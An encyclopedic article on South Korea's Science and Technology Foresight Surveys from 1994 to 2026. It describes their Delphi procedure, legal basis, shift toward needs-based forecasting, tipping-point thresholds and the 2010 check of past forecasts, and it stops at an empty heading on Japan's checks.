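# South Korea's Science and Technology Foresight Surveys: how the Delphi method was used and changed, 1994 to 2026

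## The first survey of 1994 and how the exercise became a legal duty

South Korea's Science and Technology Foresight Surveys are national studies of the technologies that may matter over the next two to three decades. About every five years, the organizers list several hundred future technologies (at first more than a thousand), each described precisely enough for experts to estimate a date for it. They then ask scientists and engineers how important each technology is, what obstacles it faces, and in what year they expect it to work, which is called its realization time. The first survey appeared in 1994 and covered the period to 2015. The seventh, under way in 2026, covers the period to 2050.

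The government is the main user of the surveys, and the results go into the S&T Basic Plan, its five-year master plan for science and technology. Choi and Choi (2015), in *Foresight for Science and Technology Priority Setting in Korea*, give policy-making as the main purpose and call informing the public equally important. Both work at the Korea Institute of S&T Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP), the public institute that now runs the surveys. The organizers also had companies in mind from the start, and 김 (1996), in *기업차원에서의 과학기술예측조사 활용방안*, discussed how firms could use the first survey. 김 wrote that nobody should expect an exact picture of the future from the exercise, but that it can help researchers choose a direction and make them look critically at their own work.

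### The Delphi method and the Japanese model

The surveys center on the Delphi method, which collects expert judgment through repeated questionnaires. The organizers first settle a list of technologies and send questions about them to a panel of experts, who answer individually. The organizers then send the questions again to those who replied, along with the group's results, and each expert may keep or change the earlier answer. An engineer who predicted a new material for 2012 might learn that half the panel had put it between 2002 and 2006, and could then revise the date or keep it. Each wave of questionnaires is called a round, and the Korean surveys use two.

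The procedure gives experts with unusual views a reason to reconsider them, without a meeting in which rank or eloquence could decide the matter. One weakness is that closer agreement among the experts in round two is not evidence that they are right.

Korea modeled its surveys on those Japan has held about every five years since 1971. In *中·長期 技術豫測을 위한 事前硏究*, a preparatory study for a full-scale forecast, 정 and 김 found only two earlier Korean attempts. In 1979 the defense ministry extended past trends to forecast tanks, aircraft and missiles, and in 1986 a technology evaluation center made a longer-range forecast by imitating the Japanese technique. They concluded that Korea needed practice before it attempted a full-scale forecast.

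According to NISTEP, the institute responsible for Japan's surveys, the organizers began with technical progress until around 2000 and worked out what society might become. Afterwards they began with the society they wanted and looked for the technologies it would need. The Korean survey of 1994 therefore followed the older, technology-first version. The Japanese series has since reached its twelfth edition, which also looks to 2050, according to *今後のテクノロジーの進展の見通し*, a set of slides from Japan's communications ministry (総務省).

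### How the first survey worked

The survey's timing reflected the government's growing research budget and technological ambitions. According to Choi and Choi, the government launched a large research program in 1992 to bring Korean technology up to the level of the G7 countries, and the national research budget passed one trillion won for the first time in 1993. The Science and Technology Policy Institute (STEPI), a government think tank, ran the first survey. In the report on the results, *제1회 과학기술예측조사(1995∼2015)* (1994), STEPI's forecasting office explained that Korea could no longer compete by copying advanced countries, so the pressing question had changed from how to develop a technology to which technology to develop.

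STEPI began in 1992 by asking about 25,000 Korean experts for ideas, and received some 30,000 suggestions. A forecasting committee of 91 people then cut these down to 1,127 items, fewer than four for every hundred suggestions, so it had a great deal of influence over what the later panel could judge. Its members came from universities (48), research institutes (24), industry (18) and elsewhere (1), and they worked in 12 subcommittees that each met three or four times.

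Respondents in round one proposed 47 more items, and STEPI added them to the second questionnaire. That made 1,174 items in 15 fields, including materials (the largest, with 131), biotechnology, transport and space. The 47 added items had no first-round results, so for them the survey was in effect a single round.

About half of the items (596) concerned the development of a technology, 393 its practical use and 108 the discovery of a basic principle, while the rest concerned wider diffusion. For every item, the panel estimated when it would arrive in Korea and in the world. STEPI also asked about importance, Korea's current research level, the best way to organize the research and the likely obstacles. More than half of the respondents rated 418 of the items highly important. The most common answer on Korea's research level, at 38.9%, was 21 to 40% of the level of the advanced countries.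 Technical difficulty was the most common obstacle at 63.0%, ahead of lack of funds (40.6%) and lack of researchers (34.6%).

STEPI approached 4,905 people for the Delphi rounds, and 1,590 of them (32.4%) answered the first round. The second round went only to those 1,590, and 1,198 (75.3%) replied. The second rate is high because the people unwilling to take part had already dropped out. The final answers came from about 24% of the people STEPI first approached.

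The report breaks respondents down by field. Because people answered in about two fields each, the 1,198 individuals appear as 2,297 entries, or roughly 150 per field on average. Holders of doctorates account for 81.6% of the entries, university staff for more than half, and people under fifty for more than four-fifths. Between 70 and 80% of respondents rated their own expertise in the field as medium or better, so 20 to 30% did not claim even medium expertise.

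Company experts were scarce. STEPI attributed this to the Korean research system, in which universities and government-funded institutes employed most of the qualified people. The explanation is plausible, but the shortage still matters for the results because a third of the items were about bringing a technology into practical use, which is largely the work of companies. Industry had also held only 18 of the 91 committee seats when the list of items was drawn up.

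STEPI also deliberately limited the survey to "seeds", meaning what science and technology could offer, and left how these technologies would change society and industry to later research. The third survey was the first to start from society's future needs.

### From STEPI to KISTEP

The first survey was the institute's own project, and the surveys became a national exercise only with the third, in 2004, according to *제4회 과학기술예측조사* (2012), the report on the fourth survey.

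In between, the work passed from STEPI to KISTEP, which separated from STEPI in 1999 under a special law on science and technology innovation. 梁, a researcher at National Taiwan University, traces the move to conflicts between ministries, which had made it hard to plan research across the government. STEPI still exists, and for the fourth survey it ran the committee that worked out what Korean society might look like in 2035.

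The second survey spans this break. Choi and Choi date the work to 1998 and 1999, but neither they nor the history in the fourth survey's report names the body in charge. Most likely it began at STEPI and ended at KISTEP. KISTEP clearly ran the third and later surveys, because by then the law had given it the job.

### The Framework Act

That law is the Framework Act on Science and Technology, which was promulgated on 16 January 2001, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT (2001). It followed a promotion act of 1967 and the special law of 1997. In *The Evolution of Korea's Basic Acts on Science and Technology*, Lee, Lee and Kim identify serious problems under the earlier laws, including the way the government drew up its master plans.

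Two provisions govern the surveys. Article 13 of the Act puts the general duty on the government. Article 22 of the enforcement decree, the presidential order that fills in the details, sets out how to carry it out. The fourth survey's report reprints both as they stood in 2012. At that time Article 22 required the National Science and Technology Commission, which coordinated research policy across ministries, to do the following:

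- carry out a forecast every five years;
- entrust the work to KISTEP;
- publish the results;
- reflect them in the S&T Basic Plan.

Individual ministries could also make forecasts in their own areas, provided they reported and published them. They had to use forecasts to choose core technologies for their own research programs.

In 2012, Article 13 required the government to compile science and technology statistics, which now have their own article, and to forecast technical trends. The current text is in 법제처's *과학기술기본법* (2026), the legislation ministry's edition of the Act as amended on 11 August 2026. It requires the government to forecast, at regular intervals, both the development of science and technology and the resulting changes in society, and to reflect the results in policy. This wording dates from 2014, and the 2026 amendment did not change it. The legal duty therefore now includes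 the social forecasting that STEPI postponed in 1994.

The five-year interval comes from the decree, not the Act. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) still lists an Article 22 on forecasting in the decree as of August 2024. Article 20 of the Act names forecasting among KISTEP's tasks, along with supporting the allocation of the national research budget and the evaluation of research programs. It also requires the institute to remain neutral toward the ministries and research institutes it deals with. The people who organize the forecast therefore work in the same institute as those who advise on spending. This makes it easier for the results to reach budget discussions, but it also gives KISTEP a good deal of influence over both the forecast and the spending advice.

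As written, the law does not bind anyone very strictly to the results. "Reflect" is a loose verb, and neither Article 13 nor the 2012 text of Article 22 specifies how many of the technologies a plan must adopt or what reasons the government must give for leaving one out.

### From the survey to the S&T Basic Plan

The government writes a new S&T Basic Plan every five years, around the time a new administration begins, so a survey is most useful if its results are ready shortly before then. The third survey did not fit that schedule, which was one reason for its revision in 2007. The revised results went into the second Basic Plan, for 2008 to 2012.

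The fourth survey, which shows the steps more fully, produced a list of 652 future technologies. According to Choi and Choi, the committees responsible for the national research budget and the ministries that fund research then reviewed the list and arrived at 120 national strategic technologies, which the third Basic Plan (2013 to 2017) adopted. Choi and Choi name the reviewers but not their criteria, so it is hard to tell how much the panel's ratings counted compared with the ministries' priorities. The safest reading is that the survey supplied the candidates, and officials and their committees chose among them.

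The lists also have later uses. Every two years KISTEP compares Korea's level in the strategic technologies with that of the United States, China, Japan and the European Union. The government also consults the survey's list when it selects a topic for its yearly technology assessment, a study of a new technology's possible good and bad effects on society. The assessments published in 2012 and 2013, for example, dealt with big data and 3D printing. One stated aim of the fifth survey was to provide basic material for the fourth Basic Plan, which covered 2018 to 2022.

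### The seven surveys

The table below lists the whole series of surveys. The technology counts come from Choi and Choi for the first four surveys and from 梁 for the fifth. *韩国科学技术预测调查及其对我国的启示* (金 and 方, 2018), a Chinese review of the Korean surveys, counts the fifth as complete by 2016, but its results came out in 2017. Ahn (2022), in *Analysis on Results and Changes in Recent Forecasting of Earthquake and Space*, takes the figures for the sixth from the science ministry's 2022 report. It lists 241 technologies, of which the largest group (47) concerns human life and health and the smallest (34) concerns manufacturing and materials.

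| Survey | Years | Responsible body | Forecast period | Future technologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1993–1994 | STEPI | 1995–2015 | 1,174 |
| Second | 1998–1999 | probably STEPI, then KISTEP | 2000–2025 | 1,155 |
| Third | 2003–2004, revised 2007 | KISTEP | 2005–2030 | 761 |
| Fourth | 2010–2011 | KISTEP | 2012–2035 | 652 |
| Fifth | results in 2017 | KISTEP | 2016–2040 | 267 |
| Sixth | results in 2022 | KISTEP | to 2045 | 241 |
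| Seventh | under way in 2026 | KISTEP | to 2050 | – |

The seventh survey has no entry in the last column because its first year covered the broader outlook. Asia Business Daily's *'AI, Climate, and Demographic Cliff' Approaching Simultaneously* announced that the first-year results would be presented on 21 May 2026. It mentioned five megatrends (large, long-lasting changes such as population decline and the spread of AI) but gave no count of technologies.

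The lists have shrunk to about a fifth of their original length. Length depends partly on how finely the organizers divide a field, so shorter lists don't necessarily mean that Korean experts now expect fewer new technologies. For example, in Ahn's comparison with Japan, the Japanese survey of 2019 contained 702 technologies, nearly three times as many as the Korean one of 2022. It had 106 on the environment, resources and energy alone, while the Korean list had 44 on energy and the environment.

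## From expert ideas to society's future needs

The first two surveys began with technologies that scientists and engineers proposed, although in the second, a framework of research areas and purposes guided the choice. In the third survey (2003–2004), KISTEP first worked out what society would need by 2030, then looked for technologies that could meet those needs.

### The third survey and its revision

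Policy makers and social scientists joined the work at this point. According to Choi and Choi, KISTEP sorted the needs into four levels (individual, social, national and global) and divided each level into narrower themes. At the individual level, for example, the theme "healthy life" included dealing with diseases, good health services and safe food. Under "dealing with diseases", KISTEP listed chronic diseases, contagious diseases and artificial organs, among others. The final list included an artificial organ that the human body does not reject.

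KISTEP's table of needs included "artificial organs", which are more a solution than a need. A patient with failing kidneys needs a way to replace kidney function, and an artificial organ is one of several options. By listing it as a need, KISTEP had partly chosen the technology before the search for technologies began.

In *제4회 과학기술예측조사*, KISTEP itself later criticized the third survey for deriving society's needs from worldwide megatrends, which produced a forecast that did not fit Korea's situation. The same trend can affect countries differently. China's growth, for instance, gives a neighboring exporter a large market close by, but also makes it vulnerable to a Chinese recession. For the 2007 revision, KISTEP therefore analyzed Korea's situation under each megatrend and worked out the implications before deciding on the needs.

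### How the fourth survey arrived at its needs

In the fourth survey (2010–2011), KISTEP built the Korean analysis into the procedure from the start. A committee of 21 experts from the humanities, social sciences and natural sciences reviewed recent reports, books and websites about the future, along with material from the German foresight company Z_punkt. It identified 25 trends that many of these sources shared and grouped them into 8 megatrends. The committee expected one of these, the rise of China, to speed up the other seven.

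KISTEP also used Google to look for emerging issues. It chose English keywords for the trends, such as "greenhouse gas" and "birth rate", and counted the web pages on which two keywords appeared together. It then calculated each pair's share of the total for all pairs, once for pages from 2004–2006 and again for 2007–2009, and treated a marked rise in share as a sign of a new issue. KISTEP identified the effect of climate change on health and the use of social networks in healthcare this way. When KISTEP drew the keywords as a network, the cluster around China had grown and moved toward the center.

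This made the procedure somewhat less dependent on the committee's impressions. The keywords still came from trends the committee already knew about, so the search could find new links between familiar subjects but was unlikely to find an unfamiliar one. English keywords were also an odd choice for a survey meant to reflect Korean conditions more closely.

The next step was to list the opportunities and threats that each trend held for Korea. KISTEP compared these with a set of basic human needs, such as health, security and a clean environment, which it had adapted from those in the third survey. Society would want to strengthen a trend that helped satisfy a basic need and to weaken or stop one that did harm. This produced 157 future needs, and KISTEP judged 115 of them to be related to science and technology.

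The trend "rapid spread of epidemics" shows how the steps fit together:

- **Korean situation:** Swine flu had killed 270 people in Korea by September 2010, and the country borders a region where new epidemics could do great damage.
- **Opportunity and threat:** The market for preventive household products would grow, but a sudden outbreak could cause social disorder and keep tourists away.
- **Needs:** Korea would have to develop new drugs and check its public health and crisis management systems.
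- **Technical solutions:** These included early identification of infected people and systems to stop infections from spreading in large buildings and subways.
- **Technologies:** The final list contained 52 items related to the trend, including 22 in medicine and 20 in farming, forestry and fisheries.

### Demand pull and technology push

Eight committees, one for each field of technology, then drew up the list of technologies. It was to include "demand pull" technologies, which would meet society's needs, and "technology push" technologies, which would emerge from scientific progress whether or not there was demand for them. Some of the latter existed only as ideas.

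The committees used the chain of trends, needs and solutions as evidence for demand pull. For technology push, they had maps of patents in 35 fields, analyses of research papers and technology roadmaps. They could also draw on suggestions from Korean experts, the lists from Korea's third survey and Japan's ninth, and novels, films and YouTube.

KISTEP classed 601 of the 652 items (92.2%) as demand pull and 51 (7.8%) as technology push. The table behind these figures counts how many trends each item relates to, and the 51 technology push items are those related to none. An item would apparently count as demand pull even if a committee first noticed the technology in a patent map and only then saw that it could help older people. KISTEP also gave the committees much of the same background material for both kinds. The split is therefore good evidence that most items had some social use, but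 it does not reliably show where the ideas came from.

KISTEP left the three trends about technology itself (information technology, life sciences and nanotechnology) out of this count. If it had included them, even fewer items would have remained in the technology push group.

The number of technologies linked to each of the other 22 trends varied widely. Growing demand for energy and resources had 152, China's economic influence 134, and low birth rates and aging 117. Social polarization had four, all of them medical, and changes in governance had three. This is partly unsurprising, since reducing inequality depends more on taxes and social policy than on inventions. The number of technologies under a trend therefore does not show how serious the problem is.

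### More exact wording

The fourth survey also changed the wording of the items. In the third survey, an item was a short prediction ending in a phrase such as "is developed" or "comes into practical use". KISTEP removed these phrases because it now wanted separate dates for when each technology would work and when people would use it widely. It also wanted the items to be more precise. The experts who had checked the first two surveys recommended that each item state its purpose, scope and method, with numbers where possible.

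KISTEP published four pairs of items to illustrate the change:

| Third survey | Fourth survey |
|---|---|
| Technology for building a solar thermal power tower at least 1,000 m high is developed | Technology for building a solar thermal power tower at least 1,000 m high |
| An artificial organ that the body does not reject comes into practical use | Technology for using animals to develop customized organs that can replace human ones |
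| Gene redesign for better food crops, medical materials and industrial materials comes into practical use | Technology for developing crops resistant to pests and diseases through genetic modification |
| A hands-on learning system based on virtual reality comes into practical use | Technology for converting 2D images into full 3D |

Only the solar tower is the same technology in both columns. The organ item now covers only organs from animals, so a mechanical organ would no longer qualify. The crop item is much narrower than before, and the last pair describes two different things. Anyone comparing the experts' predicted dates across the two surveys therefore has to check first that they refer to the same technology.

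Other items show the new precision better. One describes A4-sized color electronic paper no more than 0.3 mm thick, with a resolution of at least 400 pixels per inch. Experts can hardly disagree about what this means, and a later evaluator can measure it, but a sheet 0.4 mm thick would fail even if readers were happy with it. Another item describes concrete that lasts at least 150 years, which nobody will be able to confirm directly by 2035.

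### Scenarios and possible harm

Once the experts had estimated the dates, KISTEP used the results to describe future life to the public. In the third survey, it wrote scenarios about education, health, the labor force and security. For the fourth, it chose 13 settings, including the home, school, hospital, farming village and battlefield, and produced stories and illustrations for both 2022 and 2035. The expected dates of general use determined which technologies appeared in each year's stories and illustrations.

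In the family scenario for 2035, a couple learn that their daughter is pregnant. She has been using a portable device that predicts her most fertile days and a drug that improves her mood. Her mother then uses a home urine kit to test herself for five kinds of cancer. The story mentions in passing that the drug also helps rehabilitate criminals and that students take it before exams. It presents both uses cheerfully, although many readers would find them troubling.

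KISTEP did address such worries elsewhere by asking the panel, for the first time, whether widespread use of a technology might harm society, culture or the environment. The experts saw a relatively high risk in gene therapy for fetuses, genetically modified fish, underground waste storage and "life logs" that record a person's whole life in sound and images. KISTEP put six of the riskier technologies into a scenario and analyzed their good and bad effects. The panel answered this question after the committees had completed the list, so its concerns could influence later policy but not the choice of technologies.

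### The fifth, sixth and seventh surveys

For the fifth survey, KISTEP and the science ministry again used published literature. According to the ministry's book *기술이 세상을 바꾸는 순간* (2017), they collected well-known publications on future trends that had appeared since the fourth survey, sorted the contents under society, technology, economy, environment and politics, and merged them into 40 trends under five megatrends. The scope was again worldwide, despite criticism of the third survey, but the list included Korean unification.

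Korean concerns became more prominent in the next step, which 梁 summarizes. The organizers identified 100 issues and reduced them to 40, including the widening gap between North and South Korea and the danger that competitors would overtake Korea's key technologies. They used network analysis to sort the issues into six groups, worked out the needs behind each issue and mapped the research that might meet them. The resulting technologies included an underwater robot for rescues after accidents at sea. Some of the issues were themselves technologies, such as the spread of household robots.

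The sixth survey similarly moved from megatrends to issues to technologies. In the 2022 comparison with Japan, Ahn mentions issues such as a power grid collapse, an earthquake directly beneath a large city and mining on the Moon. The organizers proposed the listed technologies as responses to the issues.

The seventh survey's main result so far is the five megatrends that Asia Business Daily reported in May 2026. The table compares them with those of the three previous surveys.

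| Survey | Megatrends |
|---|---|
| Fourth (to 2035) | Globalization; conflict; population change; cultural diversity; depletion of energy and resources; climate and environmental problems; the rise of China; development and convergence of science and technology |
| Fifth (to 2040) | Human empowerment; innovation through hyperconnection; environmental risk; growing social complexity; restructuring of the economy |
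| Sixth (to 2045) | A digital world; changing social structure; environmental change and new resources; a changing world order; risk as a part of everyday life |
| Seventh (to 2050) | Social change and more diverse values; AI, digital transformation and innovation; population change and a shrinking society; the climate crisis and sustainability; uncertainty in the global order |

The headings are so broad that a change of name may not reflect a change in outlook. China no longer had its own megatrend after the fourth survey, but its growing influence was still one of the fifth survey's 40 trends. "Human empowerment" covered longer lives and the position of women, but also new materials and space travel. Technology appears in all four lists, so even the account of society's future starts partly from technology.

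### Does starting from needs change the list?

KISTEP's staff give practical reasons for the approach. Choi, Choi and Yang (2014), in *Procedural characteristics of the 4th Korean technology foresight*, list the new method of finding needs as a main feature of the fourth survey, and expect the improved procedure to make the results more reliable and useful. Choi and Choi add that research will do more for society if the government directs it at specific social problems. Linking technologies to needs also makes the list easier to use, because an official working on population aging can start from the 117 related technologies instead of searching through eight technical fields.

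It is less clear that the needs determine which technologies get onto the list. Artificial organs appear in the third, fourth and fifth surveys, although KISTEP changed how it identified needs each time. The 115 needs in the fourth survey include promoting the nanotechnology industry and making more use of virtual reality, which are really plans for particular technologies. The committees that made the final choice were still organized by technical field, and seven of the eight fields ended up with between 76 and 95 items each, a more even spread than society's needs would be likely to produce.

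The fifth survey started from society's needs, but its list still included basic science. One item was an explanation of dark matter, which Ahn (2017), in *Analysis of Future Geoscience and Mineral Resources Technologies in Korea and Japan*, found in the information and communication group. The item fits awkwardly among the issues it was supposed to address.

The comparison with Japan, however, offers some evidence that experts who start from society's needs tend to propose finished systems rather than the science behind them. On earthquakes, the Korean list of 2017 concentrated on early warning and damage forecasts, while the Japanese list of 2015 also included methods for exploring the Earth's interior with neutrinos, particles that pass through rock. By 2022, the Korean list included robots built into buildings that would respond to disasters and help with housework. But the Japanese list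 had 932 items, so it had far more room for specialized research.

The needs seem to have affected how experts describe and justify technologies more than which ones they think of. A proper test would give two similar committees the same background material but give only one of them the list of needs.

The technology push route is meant to include technologies that no one yet needs, and some of the official needs, such as making industry more competitive through innovation, are broad enough to cover almost any invention. Uses that people discover only once they have a device are harder to foresee. The ministry's 2017 book gives the example of the smartphone, which few people expected at its launch to be so widely used. A committee could have listed such a device as technology push, but KISTEP would probably have left it out of the volume that presents the fourth survey's results by social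 issue.

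## Estimating when technologies will arrive, and checking the estimates

Each expert on the panel names a year for a technology, and the organizers reduce these years to one date, normally the median, which is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. If eleven experts say 2001, 2002, 2003, 2003, 2004, 2005, 2006, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2020, the median is the sixth answer, 2005. If the last expert had said 2050 instead, the median would still be 2005, but the average would rise from 2006 to 2009.

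The quartiles show how much the experts disagree, not the margin of error. About a quarter of the answers fall before the lower quartile and about a quarter after the upper one. In the example, the quartiles are 2003 and 2008, so the middle half of the answers spans five years.

The science ministry's 2017 book on the fifth survey shows the answers as box plots. Each box runs from the first quartile to the third, and a line on each side extends to the furthest answer within one and a half box lengths of the box. According to the book, 99.3% of the answers lie within these lines. That is true only if the answers follow a bell curve, which is unlikely for dates because experts cannot name a year in the past but may name a very distant one.

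### Dates for Korea and for the world

According to *제1회 과학기술예측조사(1995∼2015)*, the panel in the first survey expected 711 of the 1,174 technologies to arrive in Korea between 2001 and 2005. For the world, the most common period was 1996 to 2000, which also had 711 technologies, by coincidence.

The quartiles for Korea lay one to three years apart for 172 technologies, four to five years for 656 and six to ten years for 343. STEPI interpreted the six-to-ten-year gaps as sharp disagreement. These are second-round answers, so the experts' independent opinions probably differed more than this.

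Korea's lag behind the world was two years or less for 197 technologies, three to four years for 538, five to six for 345, and seven or more for 94. The lag tended to be longest in fields that combine several technologies, such as energy and the environment.

More than twenty years later, the fifth survey produced similar results. According to 梁's summary, the most common expected gap between arrival in Korea and abroad was again three to four years, for 118 of 267 technologies (44%, against 46% in the first survey). The panel expected only 13 to arrive in Korea and abroad at the same time.

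This does not mean that Korea had failed to catch up, because each survey lists technologies that do not exist yet, so the experts always compare Korea with the leaders on the newest problems. Choi and Choi report that the panel in the fourth survey put Korea's average level at 63.4% of the leading countries' level. In 1994, the most common answer had been 21 to 40%.

### Who answered

The panels grew while the lists became shorter. The table gives Choi and Choi's figures for the second to fourth surveys, with two ratios calculated from them.

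| Survey | Answered round one | Answered round two | Share who stayed | Round-two experts per technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1,833 | 1,444 | 79% | 1.3 |
| Third | 5,414 | 3,322 | 61% | 4.4 |
| Fourth | 6,248 | 5,450 | 87% | 8.4 |

Experts usually estimate dates for several technologies, so each technology receives more answers than the last column shows. If every expert had dated ten technologies, a technology in the second survey would have received about 12 answers and one in the fourth about 84. With only 12 answers, one or two people changing their minds can move a quartile by years.

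*제4회 과학기술예측조사* reports that KISTEP approached 68,991 experts in Korea and abroad for the fourth survey. About 9% answered the first round and 8% completed both rounds. In the first survey, about a third answered the first round. The fourth survey's larger panel does not make up for its low response rate if the people who reply differ from those who don't. Researchers who work on a technology have the most reason to answer questions about it, and they may also be the most hopeful about its prospects.

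The organizers of the first two surveys also published a separate set of dates, using only the answers of experts who rated their own knowledge of a technology as high. Nobody checked these ratings, and knowing a technology well does not necessarily help an expert judge when people will pay for it.

### How far ahead the experts looked

The fourth survey was the first with separate dates for realization and general use. Choi and Choi report that the panel expected the 652 technologies to be realized in 2021 on average and to reach general use 2.7 years later. It expected 519 of them (79.6%) to be realized in Korea by 2022 and 294 to be in general use by then.

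The forecast period ran to 2035, but only 133 technologies were forecast to arrive in its last 13 years. Similarly, in the first survey, whose period ended in 2015, 95.3% of the technologies were forecast to arrive by 2010. In the fifth survey, according to 梁, experts expected 244 of the 267 technologies to arrive in Korea by 2030, ten years before the period ended.

One reason is that KISTEP defined a future technology in the fourth survey as one that would work or be in wide use by 2035, which excluded anything the committees expected later. Experts may also find it easier to propose technologies that grow out of research already under way, and those tend to have early dates.

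The long horizon was more useful for describing society, since 358 technologies were forecast to reach general use only after 2022. It produced much less information about what researchers might achieve in the 2030s, for which the 133 late technologies are more informative than the average date.

### Tipping points

One expert may take "general use" to mean use by a tenth of all households, and another may take it to mean use by nearly everyone. In the fifth survey, KISTEP and the ministry therefore chose 24 technologies that were expected to affect society greatly and defined a tipping point for each, a threshold after which the technology should spread quickly.

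According to the ministry's book, committees reduced 45 candidates to the final 24 and settled the definitions. Experts then estimated the dates in two rounds between October and December 2016. The 2,691 people who answered both rounds gave 5,158 answers, or about 215 per technology, so these dates are based on more answers than most of the earlier ones.

The basic threshold comes from the American sociologist Everett Rogers, who divided the buyers of a new product into five groups. The first two, innovators (2.5%) and early adopters (13.5%), make up 16% of the total. The book places the tipping point where these two groups have adopted the technology and the majority begins to follow. Because this rule does not suit every technology, the organizers used six kinds of threshold:

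| Kind of threshold | Example | World | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% of a market that the technology may take over completely | 16% of people with paralyzed arms and legs use a brain–computer interface | 2025 | 2032 |
| 16% of the part of a market that it may take over | Driverless cars make up 12% of new car sales | 2023 | 2028 |
| A minimum size for a network | A smart grid, or digitally managed power network, serves a metropolitan area of over a million people | 2022 | 2024 |
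| The first finished product | A commercial mobile device has a rollable color display | 2023 | 2023 |
| The first working system | A commercial tube train runs at 1,000 km/h or more | 2028 | 2033 |
| A special measure, such as safety or price | Safety technology limits multicopter drones to two accidents per million flight hours | 2020 | 2024 |

The organizers assumed that driverless cars could eventually take over 75% of the car market. The tipping point is 16% of that share, so it comes when 12% of new cars sold are driverless (0.16 × 0.75 = 0.12). If driverless cars could take over only half of the market, the threshold would be 8%. Because the threshold is a share of sales, far fewer than 12% of the cars on the road would be driverless at that point.

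The 16% figure is only a convenient boundary between groups of buyers. Rogers obtained it by dividing a bell curve of adoption dates at one standard deviation before the average. Adoption does not change suddenly at that point. On such a curve, the number of new buyers per year keeps rising until half of all eventual buyers have adopted the product.

The main advantage of the thresholds is that people can check them later by counting cars or accidents. But the thresholds differ too much to be used to compare technologies. Rollable displays reach their tipping point with one phone, while driverless cars must take an eighth of a very large market. It is also hard to see why a single tube train line should mark the start of rapid spread.

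On average, Korea is expected to reach the tipping point just under four years after the world does. Only the rollable display has the same date for both. It is unclear whether KISTEP used tipping points again in the sixth survey.

### The 2010 check

In the first half of 2010, before the main work on the fourth survey, KISTEP asked evaluators in eight fields which forecasts from the first two surveys had come true. The results are in an appendix to *제4회 과학기술예측조사*. Of the first survey's technologies, 1,119 were forecast for 2010 or earlier, and the evaluators judged all but 10, whose descriptions were unclear. They considered 470 achieved (42.4%), 331 partly achieved (29.8%) and 308 not achieved.

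Choi and Choi add the first two groups and call the total, 72.2%, the survey's accuracy rate. The second survey had a similar realization rate of 71.1%. Of its 615 technologies due by 2010, the evaluators judged 264 achieved and 173 partly achieved. Without the partial cases, the rate is 42.9%.

The partial cases make a large difference, and Choi and Choi describe two kinds. Some items combined several technologies, of which only a few existed. Others were so vague that the verdict depended on the evaluator's point of view, which means that vague wording could help a forecast count as a success.

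The realization rate is a fair measure of whether the experts chose feasible technologies, but "accuracy" is the wrong word for it because it does not depend on whether the predicted date was right. A technology that the panel expected to arrive in 1998 counts as a success even if it arrived in 2009, and so does one that arrived ten years early. The rate would also have risen if KISTEP had waited until 2020 to check, although the forecasts would have been no better.

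The same appendix contains a better test of the dates. For each fully achieved technology, KISTEP compared the forecast with the year in which the technology actually arrived:

| Difference from the forecast | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or less | 52.8% | 43.9% |
| 4–6 years | 27.4% | 29.5% |
| 7–10 years | 13.2% | 15.5% |
| 11 years or more | 6.6% | 11.0% |

About half of the achieved technologies arrived within three years of the forecast. But these percentages exclude technologies that had not fully arrived. In the first survey, the 248 technologies that arrived within three years of their forecast dates were only 22% of the 1,109 that KISTEP checked. The true share may be somewhat higher, since a technology due in 2009 could still have arrived in 2011 or 2012, within the three-year margin.

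The table does not separate early arrivals from late ones, but the 29 technologies in the second survey that missed by eleven years or more must have arrived early, in 1999 or before. The survey's forecasts began with the year 2000, so by 2010 no technology could be more than ten years late. If KISTEP's figures are right, these 29 technologies already existed when the organizers published the panel's forecasts.

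### Which forecasts came true?

KISTEP also compared realization rates across groups of technologies. The rates below include partly realized technologies, and importance and confidence are scored from 0 to 100.

| Group | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Importance 0–20 | 66.7% | 57.1% |
| Importance 21–40 | 68.2% | 53.3% |
| Importance 41–60 | 76.0% | 66.7% |
| Importance 61–80 | 77.4% | 75.2% |
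| Importance 81–100 | 71.4% | 78.2% |
| Confidence 0–20 | 62.4% | 69.8% |
| Confidence 21–40 | 73.0% | 66.6% |
| Confidence 41–60 | 87.9% | 81.4% |
| Confidence 61–80 | 82.9% | 92.6% |
| Due within 5 years | 93.8% | 57.9% |
| Due in 6–10 years | 82.6% | 75.1% |
| Due in 11 years or more | 61.4% | 66.3% |

Technologies rated as more important in the second survey were more likely to succeed, but the first survey showed almost no such link. KISTEP's explanation is that over about ten years, researchers work hardest on what they consider important, but over a longer period a technology also needs wider public support.

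Confidence was the better guide, since technologies with a confidence score above 40 did clearly better than the rest in both surveys. But about four-fifths of the technologies in each survey scored 40 or less, so the experts had little faith in most of their dates.

It is harder to judge how accuracy varied with how far ahead a forecast looked. In the first survey, the realization rate fell steadily for forecasts further ahead, but those technologies also had less time to arrive late and still count. A technology due in 2001 had nine extra years before the check, while one due in 2010 had none. In the second survey, a third of the technologies were due in 2010, and KISTEP judged them before the year was half over. That survey's nearest forecasts did poorly, but they covered only 38 technologies, nearly all in materials and chemistry.

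Distance in time may also explain part of the link with confidence, because people are usually more confident about the near future. KISTEP did not separate the two effects.

Respondents' self-rated expertise made no consistent difference to their accuracy. In the first survey, those who rated their expertise as high predicted the arrival of 46.4% of the achieved technologies to within three years, compared with 52.8% for the whole panel. In the second, the high-expertise group did better, with 50.4% against 43.9%. KISTEP concluded that later surveys might drop the expertise question and give more weight to confident answers. Choi and Choi's list of the fourth survey's questions includes neither expertise nor confidence, so the organizers apparently dropped the expertise question but did not weight answers by confidence.

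### Obstacles and missing technologies

For technologies that had not arrived, or had arrived only partly, the evaluators also chose the main obstacles. In the first survey these were technical barriers (33.0%), poor economic prospects (15.8%), lack of research funds (12.4%) and lack of demand (10.4%). The second survey's figures were very close. A rival technology had replaced the expected one in fewer than 4% of cases.

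KISTEP concluded that the 1994 panel had foreseen the obstacles well, because technical difficulties ranked first both among the obstacles the panel named and among those the evaluators found. But KISTEP counted poor economic prospects as a technical problem to make the two lists comparable, and the agreement is weaker without that step. Shortages of funding and researchers made up more than half of the obstacles the panel named, but only about a fifth of those the evaluators found. Weak economics and weak demand together made up a quarter of the obstacles the evaluators found, which is a reason to doubt the fourth survey's short average wait of 2.7 years between a working technology and general use.

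The realization rate also leaves out technologies that the surveys did not list. The evaluators named several that were important by 2010 but absent from both surveys, including smart grids, personal aircraft and treatments based on RNA interference, which switches off genes. They attributed these omissions to unexpected breakthroughs and the early surveys' neglect of social and economic needs.

### Japan's checks

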